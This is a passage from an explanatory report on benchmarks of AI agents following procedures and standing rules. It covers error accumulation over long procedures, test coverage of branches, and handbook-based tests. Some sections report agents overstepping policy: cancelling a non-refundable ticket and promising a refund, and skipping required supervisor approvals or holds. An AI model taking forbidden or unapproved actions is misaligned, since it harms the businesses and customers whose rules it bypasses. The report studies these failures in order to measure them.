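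Panda and colleagues also examined how runs failed. Many ended without an answer in the required format, and the share of runs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures. Missing answers can therefore explain at most about 25 of the 43 points lost. In other runs, the model wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained or answered before working through them. As procedures got longer, the two smallest DeepSeek-R1 imitators also wrote out too many steps more often. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

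The prompt probably caused some of this. It contains an instruction to show all intermediate steps and, a few lines later, an instruction that the output "must contain only the tagged answer". The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, often gave the answer with no steps, which follows the second instruction but violates the first. But the prompt was the same at every length, so the contradiction alone doesn't explain why models did worse on longer procedures.

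A more serious problem is that some steps become much harder than others. Repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and the scoring compares answers to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. So part of the decline comes from failing at very hard arithmetic, not from losing track of the steps.

### The arithmetic of small errors

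Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 9 steps | 30 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 91% | 74% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the success rate drops to some level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step reaches 69 steps, and one with 99.9% reaches 693. Two models that score almost the same on a test of single steps can thus differ tenfold in how long a procedure they can handle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) calls failure inevitable over thousands of steps even at 99.9% accuracy, and the formula gives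 a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000.

The formula is useful for intuition but fits the averages from the arithmetic test badly. A success rate of 63% over 5 steps implies about 91% per step, which predicts a success rate of 0.63¹⁹, or about 0.02%, over 95 steps. The observed rate was 20%. Working backwards from that 20% gives 92% over 5 steps, far above the observed 63%.

Averaging could produce this mismatch even if the formula held for every model. If half the runs had a success rate of 99% per step and the other half 80%, the two halves would succeed 95% and 33% of the time at 5 steps, for an average of 64%. At 95 steps, the weaker half would almost never succeed and the stronger half would succeed 38% of the time, for an average of 19%. These averages are very close to the reported figures. The actual runs varied at least this much, since the models' overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% to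 60% and some operations were much harder than others.

This explanation is plausible but unproven; testing it would require a separate curve for each model and operation. Steps that don't affect the final answer may also contribute. In one of the published examples, the model computes S₆, but the final value S₇ uses only S₂ and S₅, so a model could get S₆ wrong, or skip it, and still return the right answer.

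Evidence also suggests that the rate isn't constant within a single model. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. They report that the constant-rate formula fits poorly, and propose a curve with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible ways an answer can go wrong. When q is 2, the predicted accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

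This curve stays flat and then drops. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is practically 100% at length 30, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If real models behave like this, a perfect score on 30-step procedures is weak evidence about 100-step ones. The curve matched most of the data, though its two adjustable numbers make a good match easier. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method.

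### Models misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed an even plainer task. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up the word's number, and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. When the models had to answer without writing out any working, even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15.

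Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. This may have been because the text was getting longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes in the conversation led it to make more. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes contributed. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over many turns, and the largest were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. But a history full of errors still lowered the accuracy of larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a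 record full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, whereas DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six.

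All of those models are now old, but newer ones still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes that must play out in stages. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short scenes. Its score fell less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, so the harness matters here too. However, the benchmark tests writing code for a scene rather than following given steps, and scenes with more stages may be harder in other ways.

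The closest thing to a later replication, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), tested a single small model. Qwen3 8B, without written reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it counted the records so far, added two numbers and flagged any code it had already seen. It made no counting errors over 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one past count in the history to a number 10 too high, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

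The model kept adding 1 correctly, so it carried one error forward without making new ones, which isn't quite self-conditioning. For an office the result might be just as bad, because a wrong balance in step 3 would still be wrong in step 300. The reminder also came from a program that already had the right count.

Other additions to the conversation made performance worse. When irrelevant text came before each step, the model miscounted in every run. When the rules were repeated before each step, the model had made mistakes in spotting repeated codes by step 25 in all eight runs. Results from one small model are weak evidence against reminders in general, but they are a reason to test reminders before relying on them.

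Sinha and colleagues found that models made fewer errors if they saw only the most recent turns. This works when the running total contains everything the next step needs, but at the refund desk it could hide the supervisor's refusal from the model. To see whether self-conditioning also happens in more realistic work, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% looked similar, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

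### Failing with the method in hand

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. The well-known dispute that followed was mostly about whether this showed a limit on reasoning. But in one experiment the prompt included the solution algorithm, so the models only had to carry it out, and they still failed at about the same size.

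Critics objected to how the test was set up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but this doesn't affect the Hanoi result. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models wrote a correct program for solving the 15-disk puzzle when asked. So they knew the method, and the obstacle was listing thousands of moves.

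Shojaee and colleagues replied that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, far below the output limit. The limit is therefore not a good explanation for failures on the smaller puzzles.

On procedure following, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics' program shows that a model can know a method, and the original experiment shows that a model can fail to carry out a method even when given it. That failure matters to someone who needs all 255 moves done, whether or not it counts as a failure of reasoning.

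It matters whether the errors are random slips, because if they are, running each step several times and taking a vote should help. Raju and Netrapalli repeated the Hanoi test with shuffled disk labels and a simple rule for choosing each move, and concluded that small random errors had accumulated. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that voting works well for Hanoi but not for a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. They supplied the strategy, ran every move as a separate request and took a vote among GPT-5.2's answers. The model finished the 224-move checkers puzzle every time, never finished the 255-move one, and finished the 288-move one 96% of the time.

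That pattern comes from a few hard steps rather than from length. The model got those steps wrong more than half the time, so voting usually picked the wrong answer. The hard steps differed between models. Letting the model look eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed raised success on the 255-move puzzle from 0 to 100%. Anyone testing a written procedure therefore has reason to record where each run first goes wrong, because an agent that fails 20% of cases at one step may need only that step rewritten.

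### Letting a program do the steps

An obvious objection to all these tests is that nobody needs a language model to do them. A model with a code tool could turn the 95 lines of arithmetic into a program and run it, much as Panda and colleagues did to get their correct answers. Fujisawa and colleagues accept that a general model that solves their tasks this way is versatile, but say the benchmark would then no longer measure how well it follows steps.

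The objection is right as practical advice. A procedure should be written as a program if every step is exact and all the inputs are available at the start. In the refund procedure, a program can count the days since delivery and compare the price with $200 more reliably than a model can. It can also keep the list of completed steps, so the model would not have to do the kind of bookkeeping that went wrong in the ledger experiment.

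But a program can't do the whole refund procedure by itself, partly because the photo has to be judged. The photo and the supervisor's answer also arrive partway through, perhaps a day later, and either may be unclear. If the customer sends a photo of the wrong item along with a question about another order, the agent has to deal with that and then return to step 4. The same goes for any procedure whose steps depend on reading free text, on talking to people or on events that nobody can schedule. Sinha and colleagues add that choosing the right tools in the right order itself requires reliable execution.

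Writing the program also requires interpreting the text. If the text refers to "recent refunds" without giving a number of days, whoever writes the code has to pick one, and the program will then apply that choice consistently to every case.

### What long lists leave out

Panda and colleagues list branching, outside tools and interaction among the things their benchmark does not cover. Because every step applies to every case, doing more of the list is always better, and a model can score well without showing that it can leave out a step that doesn't apply. At the refund desk, an agent that always carried out every step would pay the customer who reported the damage after three months. The arithmetic also gives the model no reason to skip a step, whereas an impatient customer might.

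Length may not be the main difficulty in office work. SOP-Bench, one of the newer procedure benchmarks, compares long procedures with branching ones. A refund case has at most nine steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would make a random slip in about 9% of the cases that take all nine. If an agent pays a quarter of its expensive refunds without asking the supervisor, the number of steps is probably not the reason.

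## Conditions, branches and the paths a test set covers

One case can test every step of a procedure with no decision points. When a procedure has decision points, each case follows only one path, so the choice of cases determines which mistakes a test can find. For example, a case about a broken $60 kettle never goes to the supervisor, so it can't show whether the agent would have asked for approval on something expensive.

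### How random cases miss rare mistakes

Suppose the shop draws its test cases at random from past claims. Customers report 90% of damage in time, 80% of the items cost $200 or less, supervisors grant 95% of approvals, and 3% of customers have had two recent refunds. If these facts are independent, multiplying the rates along each of the six paths gives that path's share of the cases.

| Path | Calculation | Share of cases |
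|---|---|---|
| Late report | 0.1 | 10% |
| $200 or less, refund | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 | 69.84% |
| $200 or less, fraud team | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.03 | 2.16% |
| Over $200, supervisor refuses | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.90% |
| Over $200, approved, refund | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.97 | 16.59% |
| Over $200, approved, fraud team | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.03 | 0.51% |

An agent that never checks the refund history reaches the wrong ending only on the two paths that end with the fraud team. Those paths make up about 2.7% of cases (2.16% + 0.51%), so the agent reaches the right ending in the other 97.3%. An agent that never contacts the supervisor reaches the right ending in 99.1% of cases, because supervisors rarely refuse.

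These figures are for an outcome check. A process check would detect the missing look-up in every case that reaches step 5, which is 89% of them.

Drawing more random cases improves coverage only slowly. A random sample of 100 has about a one in 15 chance of containing no fraud case. The shop would need 583 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest path at least once, while six deliberately chosen cases would cover every path.

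A set with one case per path has the opposite problem, because it gives rare paths more weight than they have in real claims. The agent that ignores refund history would fail two of the six cases and score 67%, although it would get 97.3% of real claims right. The shop can get both figures by reporting results for each path and then weighting them by how common each path is. It may still care more about a rare path than about others that are just as rare or more common, since the fraud check exists for the customers who are costing the shop money.

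### Measures of coverage

A program with "if" statements, like a procedure with conditions, does different things in different cases, so software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise. The same measures work for written procedures.

| Measure | What full coverage requires | Fewest refund cases |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every action happens at least once | 4 |
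| Branch coverage | Every decision point goes each way at least once | 4 |
| Path coverage | Every path happens at least once | 6 |

Four cases achieve statement coverage if each "stop" counts as an action: a late report, an espresso machine whose refund the supervisor refuses, a kettle bought by someone with two recent refunds, and an ordinary kettle. The supervisor never says yes in these cases, so an agent that stopped after every request for approval, whatever the answer, would pass all four.

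Replacing the ordinary kettle case with an approved espresso machine case gives full branch coverage. But an agent that skips the fraud check whenever a supervisor has given approval would still pass, because the only customer with two recent refunds bought a cheap kettle. Only path coverage guarantees a case with both an approval and two recent refunds. The branch set also leaves out the ordinary kettle case, which makes up 70% of the shop's real work.

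The number of test cases needed for path coverage grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no decision points in a row, none of which ends the case early, produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. If the agent may keep asking for a better photo, the number of paths has no limit.

A single decision point can also join several conditions. Suppose the shop pays only if the report is in time, the photo shows damage and the customer has confirmed. These three conditions have eight combinations, but testers can manage with four cases: one in which all three hold, and three in which a different one fails each time. An agent that ignores the photo will wrongly pay in the case where the only failure is that the photo shows no damage. Testing n conditions joined by "and" this way takes n + 1 cases instead of 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need 11 instead of 1,024. For conditions joined by "or", testers use one case in which all of them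 fail, and then one for each condition in which only that condition holds. This is the idea behind modified condition/decision coverage, a software-testing standard that requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself.

The shortcut detects ignored conditions, but it can miss an agent that handles one failed condition correctly and makes mistakes when two fail together. It also doesn't test boundaries, such as a report on day 14 versus one on day 15.

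All these measures also rely on the assumption that cases on the same path will be handled the same way. This is usually true of a conventional program, because two late claims go through the same lines of code, but a language model might refuse a politely worded late claim and pay an angry one. Covering each path once is therefore a minimum, and a path needs several differently worded cases before a pass is good evidence that the model handles it correctly.

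### Generating cases from conditions

Writing a case for every combination by hand is slow. Li, Huang and colleagues automated most of this work in *AgentOrca* (March 2025), and by June they had expanded the benchmark and renamed it *SOPBench*. It has over 900 test cases in seven areas of customer service, with 167 tools. In each case, a customer asks for a service, and the agent must check the service's conditions before providing or refusing it. The conditions combine in four ways, which can be nested.

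| Type | Example from a motor vehicle office |
|---|---|
| Single | Renew a vehicle only if it has valid insurance |
| And | Schedule a driving test only if the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test |
| Or | Accept either a password or a social security number as identification |
| Chain | Before renewing insurance, check that the customer has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle has insurance |

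The researchers created the cases by switching conditions on and off. For each chosen combination, GPT-4o wrote a matching customer request and starting database, for about 1.4 cents per case. The illustration in the first version uses a driving test with three conditions: the customer's age, eligibility for the test and a valid time slot. It shows a case where all three hold and others where just one fails, as in the n + 1 method. The researchers then ran each case to confirm that it had the expected outcome.

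A paired program determines the correct answer, using a coded version of the conditions that the agent reads in ordinary language. A run passes only if the agent takes no action the program forbids, the final database matches the program's, and the agent completes the required verifications before the action. Without the last requirement, an agent could schedule a driving test for a 30-year-old without looking up the customer's age, and pass by luck.

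In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o passed 69% of the first version's 663 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. Models rarely called a tool incorrectly. Their most common error was skipping required checks or doing them in the wrong order.

Newer scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a November study of ways to improve agents, reports a best score of 73.1 on SOPBench, from GPT-5.6 Sol with reusable instructions refined using past results. Of the failures the study labelled, 79% were procedural. *Compile, Then Page* reports 88.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, on 819 tasks from all seven areas. That model received the rules as program-like text, and its score rose to 92.9% when software showed it only the part it was working on. The two studies used different harnesses, so the gap doesn't mean the cheaper model follows procedures better.

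The mix of cases matters here, as it did at the refund desk. The correct response was to refuse in 86 of the 125 banking tasks that *Compile, Then Page* kept. An agent that refused every request would therefore make the right decision 69% of the time without ever providing a service, so refusals and correctly provided services need separate scores.

A path can also be impossible to complete in the test environment. *Compile, Then Page* left out nine banking tasks that had no passing run in the original results. For two of the three services involved, it traced the problem to faults in the simulator. If the omitted tasks count as failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best banking score falls from 92.8% to 86.6%. Anyone building a test set from a procedure should complete every path at least once before counting a failure on it against an agent.

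### Every path through a graph

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards path coverage with JourneyBench, a benchmark for customer-support agents. It represents each procedure as a graph whose nodes are tasks, such as verifying an applicant's identity. Each node specifies the available tools and the conditions for moving to the next task. The graph has no loops, so a program can list every path.

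A language model drafted ten of these graphs. Five contact-centre workers reviewed each one for logic, consistency and suitable difficulty, and only four satisfied all five. The benchmark uses three, covering telecommunications, online retail and loan applications. To send an agent down a particular path, the researchers fix the tool results that control the branching. For instance, they can set an applicant's risk level to "acceptable" and see whether the agent continues.

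Each path yields an ordinary case. The researchers then make variants in which the customer doesn't supply necessary information or a tool fails, so the agent must not take later steps that depend on the missing information or the tool's result. The variants with missing information are like the case of the customer who never sends a photo, which the refund procedure doesn't cover. The full set contains 703 conversations, in which GPT-4o plays the customer.

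A conversation scores zero if any tool call is missing, extra or misplaced. Otherwise, its score is the share of correct values that the agent supplied to the tools.

Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of giving agents the procedure. One puts the whole text in the model's instructions. The other gives the model one task at a time, and a program chooses the next task based on the tool results.

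| Model | How it gets the procedure | Ordinary case | Failed tool | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All at once | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o | One task at a time | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | All at once | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One task at a time | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.453 |

These models are old, but the pattern is informative. Having a program choose the branches made no difference for GPT-4o in ordinary cases. It helped when something went wrong, because the agent with the full text often carried on without a result or detail it needed. A test set made only of ordinary paths would have missed almost all of this benefit. Haiku, a weaker model, benefited in every kind of case.

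The simulated customer caused some of the failures by making up details or ending the conversation before the procedure was complete. Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which uses the one-task-at-a-time design in its own products, so they had a commercial reason to hope it would perform best. The procedures are also short, averaging 3.3 tool calls per conversation.

### Procedures taken from business logs

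SOPBench and JourneyBench use procedures created for the test. Wang and colleagues built SOP-Maze from 300,000 logged requests that Meituan's departments had sent to language models, with the users' consent. They filtered the requests, grouped similar ones, and took the 23 largest groups as their business scenarios. They worked with the departments to choose inputs that reflected the users' difficulties with language models. This produced 397 tasks, which are divided into 3,422 subtasks in the version published in July 2026.

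This selection is nearly the opposite of a random draw. It finds hard cases efficiently, but Meituan can't learn from a score on them how often a model fails on an average day.

The procedures and their output requirements average 5,040 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). The model reads a procedure and some input, usually a conversation, and answers in a fixed format. It doesn't use tools or take actions. When the answer is a free-form reply, the model must also give the number of the matching reply in the procedure, so a program can score it.

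Thirteen of the scenarios are wide, with at most three levels of decisions but sometimes more than ten options at a single decision. They include classifying complaints and extracting key facts from a conversation. The other ten, such as handling a restaurant reservation, are deep, with long chains of dependent decisions. A wide procedure has about 58 end points on average, while the benchmark has about 17 tasks per scenario. If each task reaches one end point, most end points in a wide procedure go untested.

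A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in a valid format scores 0.2, and an answer in an invalid format scores 0. Claude Opus 4, with written reasoning, got 131 of the 397 tasks right. Another 227 answers were wrong but in a valid format, and 39 were invalid. Its score was therefore

(131 + 0.2 × 227) / 397 = 0.44,

which Wang and colleagues report as 44, although only 33% of its answers were correct. A model that formatted everything perfectly and got every task wrong would score 20. They acknowledge that the 0.2 has no particular theoretical basis. Readers should keep it in mind when they see the many scores of exactly 20 in the results for wide procedures, since most of these probably mean that the model got nothing right.

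Wang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three overlapping types. Of Claude Opus 4's 227 valid but wrong answers, 151 involved "route blindness", in which the model takes the wrong branch or skips a step. One procedure gives priority to step 9 if a question involves both steps 3 and 9, but models tended to follow step 3. In the deep procedures, models often decided too early that the requirements for the next step had been met.

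Models misunderstood the conversation in 149 of the answers. In one conversation, a customer threatens to complain and then lets the matter go, but models still record a complaint. In another, a driver's one-word answer is mixed up with spoken directions from the car's navigation system. The remaining type, calculation errors, appeared in 60 answers, some of them in working out how long a customer had waited for a reply.

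### Whether branching itself is the difficulty

Some evidence suggests that models struggle on these benchmarks because procedures branch. In AgentOrca, most models passed fewer tasks as the number of conditions increased. Wang and colleagues also tested models on bulk orders, a scenario they chose because it needs no calculation and contains no ambiguous conversation. When they left the full procedure in place but asked only about the rule that had caused trouble, accuracy rose sharply. Removing the irrelevant parts of the procedure then improved accuracy only a little more. The models could apply the rule, so the difficulty seems to have come from combining it with the others.

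But GPT-4o's pass rate in AgentOrca stayed steady as the number of conditions grew, and it scored 0.87 on JourneyBench's ordinary branching cases when given the whole procedure. These results suggest that a good 2024 model could already handle a moderate number of branches. Li and colleagues add that difficulty depends on the kind of condition and the subject matter as well as the number of conditions.

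In SOP-Maze, all 18 models did better on deep procedures, which have long chains of decisions, than on wide ones, which have many similar options. Claude Opus 4 with written reasoning scored 60 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones. Excluding credit for format, it got roughly half of the deep tasks right and fewer than a fifth of the wide ones. Choosing among similar options may be harder than making several decisions in a row, though the comparison is imperfect because the wide tasks also involve different kinds of work.

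Other failures have little to do with branches. When Wang and colleagues removed the procedure and asked models directly about a sarcastic customer, the models were still right only about 70% of the time. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 calculated reply delays correctly 40% of the time within the full task but 90% of the time when asked directly, so it could do the calculation but often got it wrong in the middle of a procedure.

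How a procedure is written strongly affects how well models follow it. *Compile, Then Page* converted SOPBench's official banking rules into a code-like layout without changing the text of any condition or the number of branches, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate rose from 70.4% to 84.8%. The same change lowered the score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B by 12.8 points, so code-like text does not help every model. A fuller conversion, which also explained how to verify each condition, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate to 86.4%. Nearly all of that improvement was in correct refusals, which rose from 68.6% to 93.0%, while its success at providing services hardly changed.

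Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, argue that vague instructions, not complex procedures, hold agents back. They rewrote the procedures in *SOP-Bench* (2025), an Amazon benchmark separate from SOPBench. The new versions name the exact tool for each step, give numerical thresholds and cover unusual cases. With them, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83% across 12 areas of work. Adding words like "MUST" and "SHOULD" without the other details had almost no effect.

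Their result probably overstates the benefit somewhat. They corrected faults in the rewritten procedures using pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for the test. The gain also fell from 22 points to about 18 when they counted only successes in which the agent had called at least half of the expected tools. That is still a large effect for a change of wording, and it makes low scores harder to interpret, because an agent that misses a branch may have been given a badly written one. In one of the customer-service procedures, the instructions led agents to consider escalating a case before considering whether it was already resolved. Reversing that order cut one accuracy loss from 14 points to 4.

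The same study contains evidence that branching does cause trouble. When Schabert and Peters had a server release the rewritten instructions one step at a time, accuracy fell on two procedures that are decision trees, by 21.6 points on video classification and 14 points on one of the tasks about abuse of referral schemes. In JourneyBench, by contrast, giving the agent one task at a time helped. JourneyBench's program uses the result of each task to choose the next one, while this server released steps in a fixed order and left the agent to handle the branches without seeing what lay ahead. The losses may therefore come more from hiding the rest of a decision tree than from the tree itself.

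None of these studies changed only the number of decision points while keeping the subject, length and wording the same. The shop could try this on a small scale by changing step 4 to require approval for every item, whatever its price, which would remove one decision point and barely change the length. It could then give an agent the same expensive claims under both versions. If the agent contacted the supervisor every time under the new version but only sometimes under the old one, the price condition would be the likely cause of the skipped approvals. If it skipped the supervisor equally often under both, the shop would have to look for another explanation.

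## Standing rules, stop conditions and who may give an order

In most of the tests described so far, the task is to carry out a given procedure. In much office work, by contrast, someone asks for something in ordinary words, and the rules for whether and how to do it are in a document that the request may not mention.

Suppose the shop asks its agent to handle the day's emails. In one, the head of marketing tells the agent to refund a well-known customer's $340 espresso machine by this evening. The email doesn't mention the refund procedure, but step 4 still applies, and the head of marketing isn't a supervisor at the refund desk. The agent should ask a supervisor and hold the refund until it gets an answer.

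The refund procedure here is a standing document, which means its rules apply to every task of a certain kind, whoever asks and however they word the request. An agent has little else to go on if it ignores a procedure that is the whole assignment, but it can ignore a standing document and still complete the request quickly and competently. The head of marketing would probably be pleased with the result.

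### Short policies shared by many tasks

τ-bench, which the customer-service software company Sierra released in 2024, was an early test of this kind. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original release. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund or a different flight. The agent has a written policy, tools for looking things up and tools for changing records.

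The scoring checks outcomes. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to AI models, describes the method for the benchmark's second version on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard. A program runs the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires, such as a total. The agent must pass both checks.

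In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. The policy forbids cancelling such a ticket. GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it correctly refused.

The right response to that customer leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent must refuse. If none of those tasks requires a particular message, an idle agent could score 48%.

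The benchmark has had two major updates, in June 2025 and March 2026 according to Barres, the first author of τ²-bench. The first added telecom support, where the customer has to carry out some of the steps. The second, τ³-bench, corrected faulty tasks and added spoken conversations and a banking domain in which the agent has to search a collection of documents for the relevant information.

Scores have risen a lot since 2024, when GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In early December 2026, the best airline score on OpenRouter's leaderboard was 80.0%, and the top 23 entries were within about three points of each other. The leader was GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, which suggests that these tasks no longer separate strong models well. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host a model.

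Retail and telecom look closer to solved. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* in August, at 91.9%. It also leads LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects developers' own figures, at 99.3%. Banking is much harder. Sierra estimated that scores could still improve by about 63 points, which implies a best score of about 37%, but it made that estimate when Claude Opus 4.7 was among the newest models.

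These percentages are averages over single runs. A refund desk sees the same kinds of case again and again, so it also needs to know whether an agent gets them right every time. τ-bench introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

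where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent with three successes in four runs gets 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4.

Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 four times on each airline task. It passed 64% of the runs, but only 46% of the tasks on all four runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 17% of them all four times (0.64⁴), so the model reliably handled some requests and failed others. Sierra found that some models with lower overall scores were much more consistent than higher-scoring ones.

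On telecom, the same model passed 38% of runs, while the average of the developers' figures on LLM Stats is 79%. The set-ups may differ, so outside researchers' and developers' results shouldn't be ranked together.

### Long handbooks with altered rules

According to Surge AI, a company that sells training and evaluation data to AI developers, τ-bench's policies are three to five pages long, and every task in a domain uses the same policy. A model that has practised on similar tasks could learn the airline's rules and hardly need to read them. Surge's own benchmark, described in *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer documents and changes the rules for every task.

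The benchmark has 65 tasks set in ten fictional companies, two each in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task comes with a handbook in PDF, Word or web page form, which runs from 20 to 124 pages, with a median of 37. Specialists in those fields wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies. Task builders then altered the rules that each task depends on. One version might accept a laboratory result for six months and another for twelve. Other changes affect who can authorise a dismissal, or the amount above which an expense needs a manager's approval.

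These changes catch an agent that relies on another version of the handbook, but they don't protect against training on the 65 tasks themselves, which Surge has published in a format suitable for both training and testing.

The requests are short, with a median of 53 words. In one, a manager asks the agent to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook, so the agent has to work out which of several hundred rules matter. The agent has 82 tools for working with files, email, chat, a calendar, a task tracker and an online shop. The files include irrelevant documents and outdated versions, and two tasks include an old copy of the handbook. A typical run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

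Each task has 3 to 27 criteria, and each criterion is a small program that inspects the final files and records. Of the 824 criteria across all tasks, 592 check that something required has happened, and 232 (28%) check that something forbidden hasn't.

One task, for the fictional Crestwood University, shows how the two kinds work together. A manager asks the agent to add exit interviews for departing employees to a colleague's calendar. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, including three interviews at the right times. The mailbox must still contain the same seven emails. An agent that scheduled the interviews correctly but then emailed the employees about them would fail. This is strict, since some managers would welcome the email, but the manager asked only for the calendar entries.

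Every task has at least one required result, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing, as it can in some τ-bench tasks. In several tasks the agent has to stop, which means recording a hold, notifying the right person and leaving the requested action undone. Seven tasks have no criterion for forbidden actions. The programs inspect only the final records, so they can also miss a skipped check if skipping it left no trace there.

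### Scores in July and November

Panavas and colleagues tested 20 models, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of the 30 resulting configurations four times on every task. A run passed only if it met every criterion. The best configuration in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, passed 36.2% of its runs.

That figure is already out of date. In November, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* showed much higher scores for the four developers on its list.

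| Developer | Best in July 2026 | Best in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36.2% (Claude Fable 5) | 52.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| xAI | 15.8% (Grok 4.5) | 44.0% (Grok 4.7) |
| Google | 11.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 36.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Meta | 13.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) | 33.9% (Muse Spark 1.3) |

None of the six models on the November list is from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.5% in July. With only 65 tasks, gaps of a few points mean little, but these increases are far larger. Some of the improvement may come from practice on the published tasks and the rest from real progress at following handbooks, but the scores alone can't separate the two.

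Surge has a commercial interest in the results, because a low score on a test of standing rules suggests that developers need more training data of the kind it sells. But the tasks and scoring programs are published, so others can check whether the failures are fair.

The strict rule explains much of the low scores. When Panavas and colleagues forgave one failed criterion per run, Claude Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort rose from 21.9% to about 46%. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 21.5% to about 32%, so its failed runs tended to miss more than one criterion.

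Even Opus 4.8's failures were more concentrated in particular tasks than random slips would be. Tasks average about 13 criteria. If the model met each criterion independently, its strict pass rate of 21.9% would imply about 89% per criterion, and forgiving one miss per task would raise its score to about 57%. The actual score was 46%. The calculation is rough because tasks differ in length and difficulty, but a single bad decision can easily break several criteria. For example, an agent that dismisses someone without the authority to do so also files a ticket, changes the staff list and announces the departure.

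How much a near miss matters depends on which criterion the agent failed. An email with the wrong subject line is less serious than a payment made without approval, which may be irreversible. Panavas and colleagues write that the missed criterion is frequently a control, such as an approval or a required hold, but don't give a count. A separate score on the 232 criteria for forbidden actions could show how often each model did something it was not allowed to do.

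### How agents broke the rules

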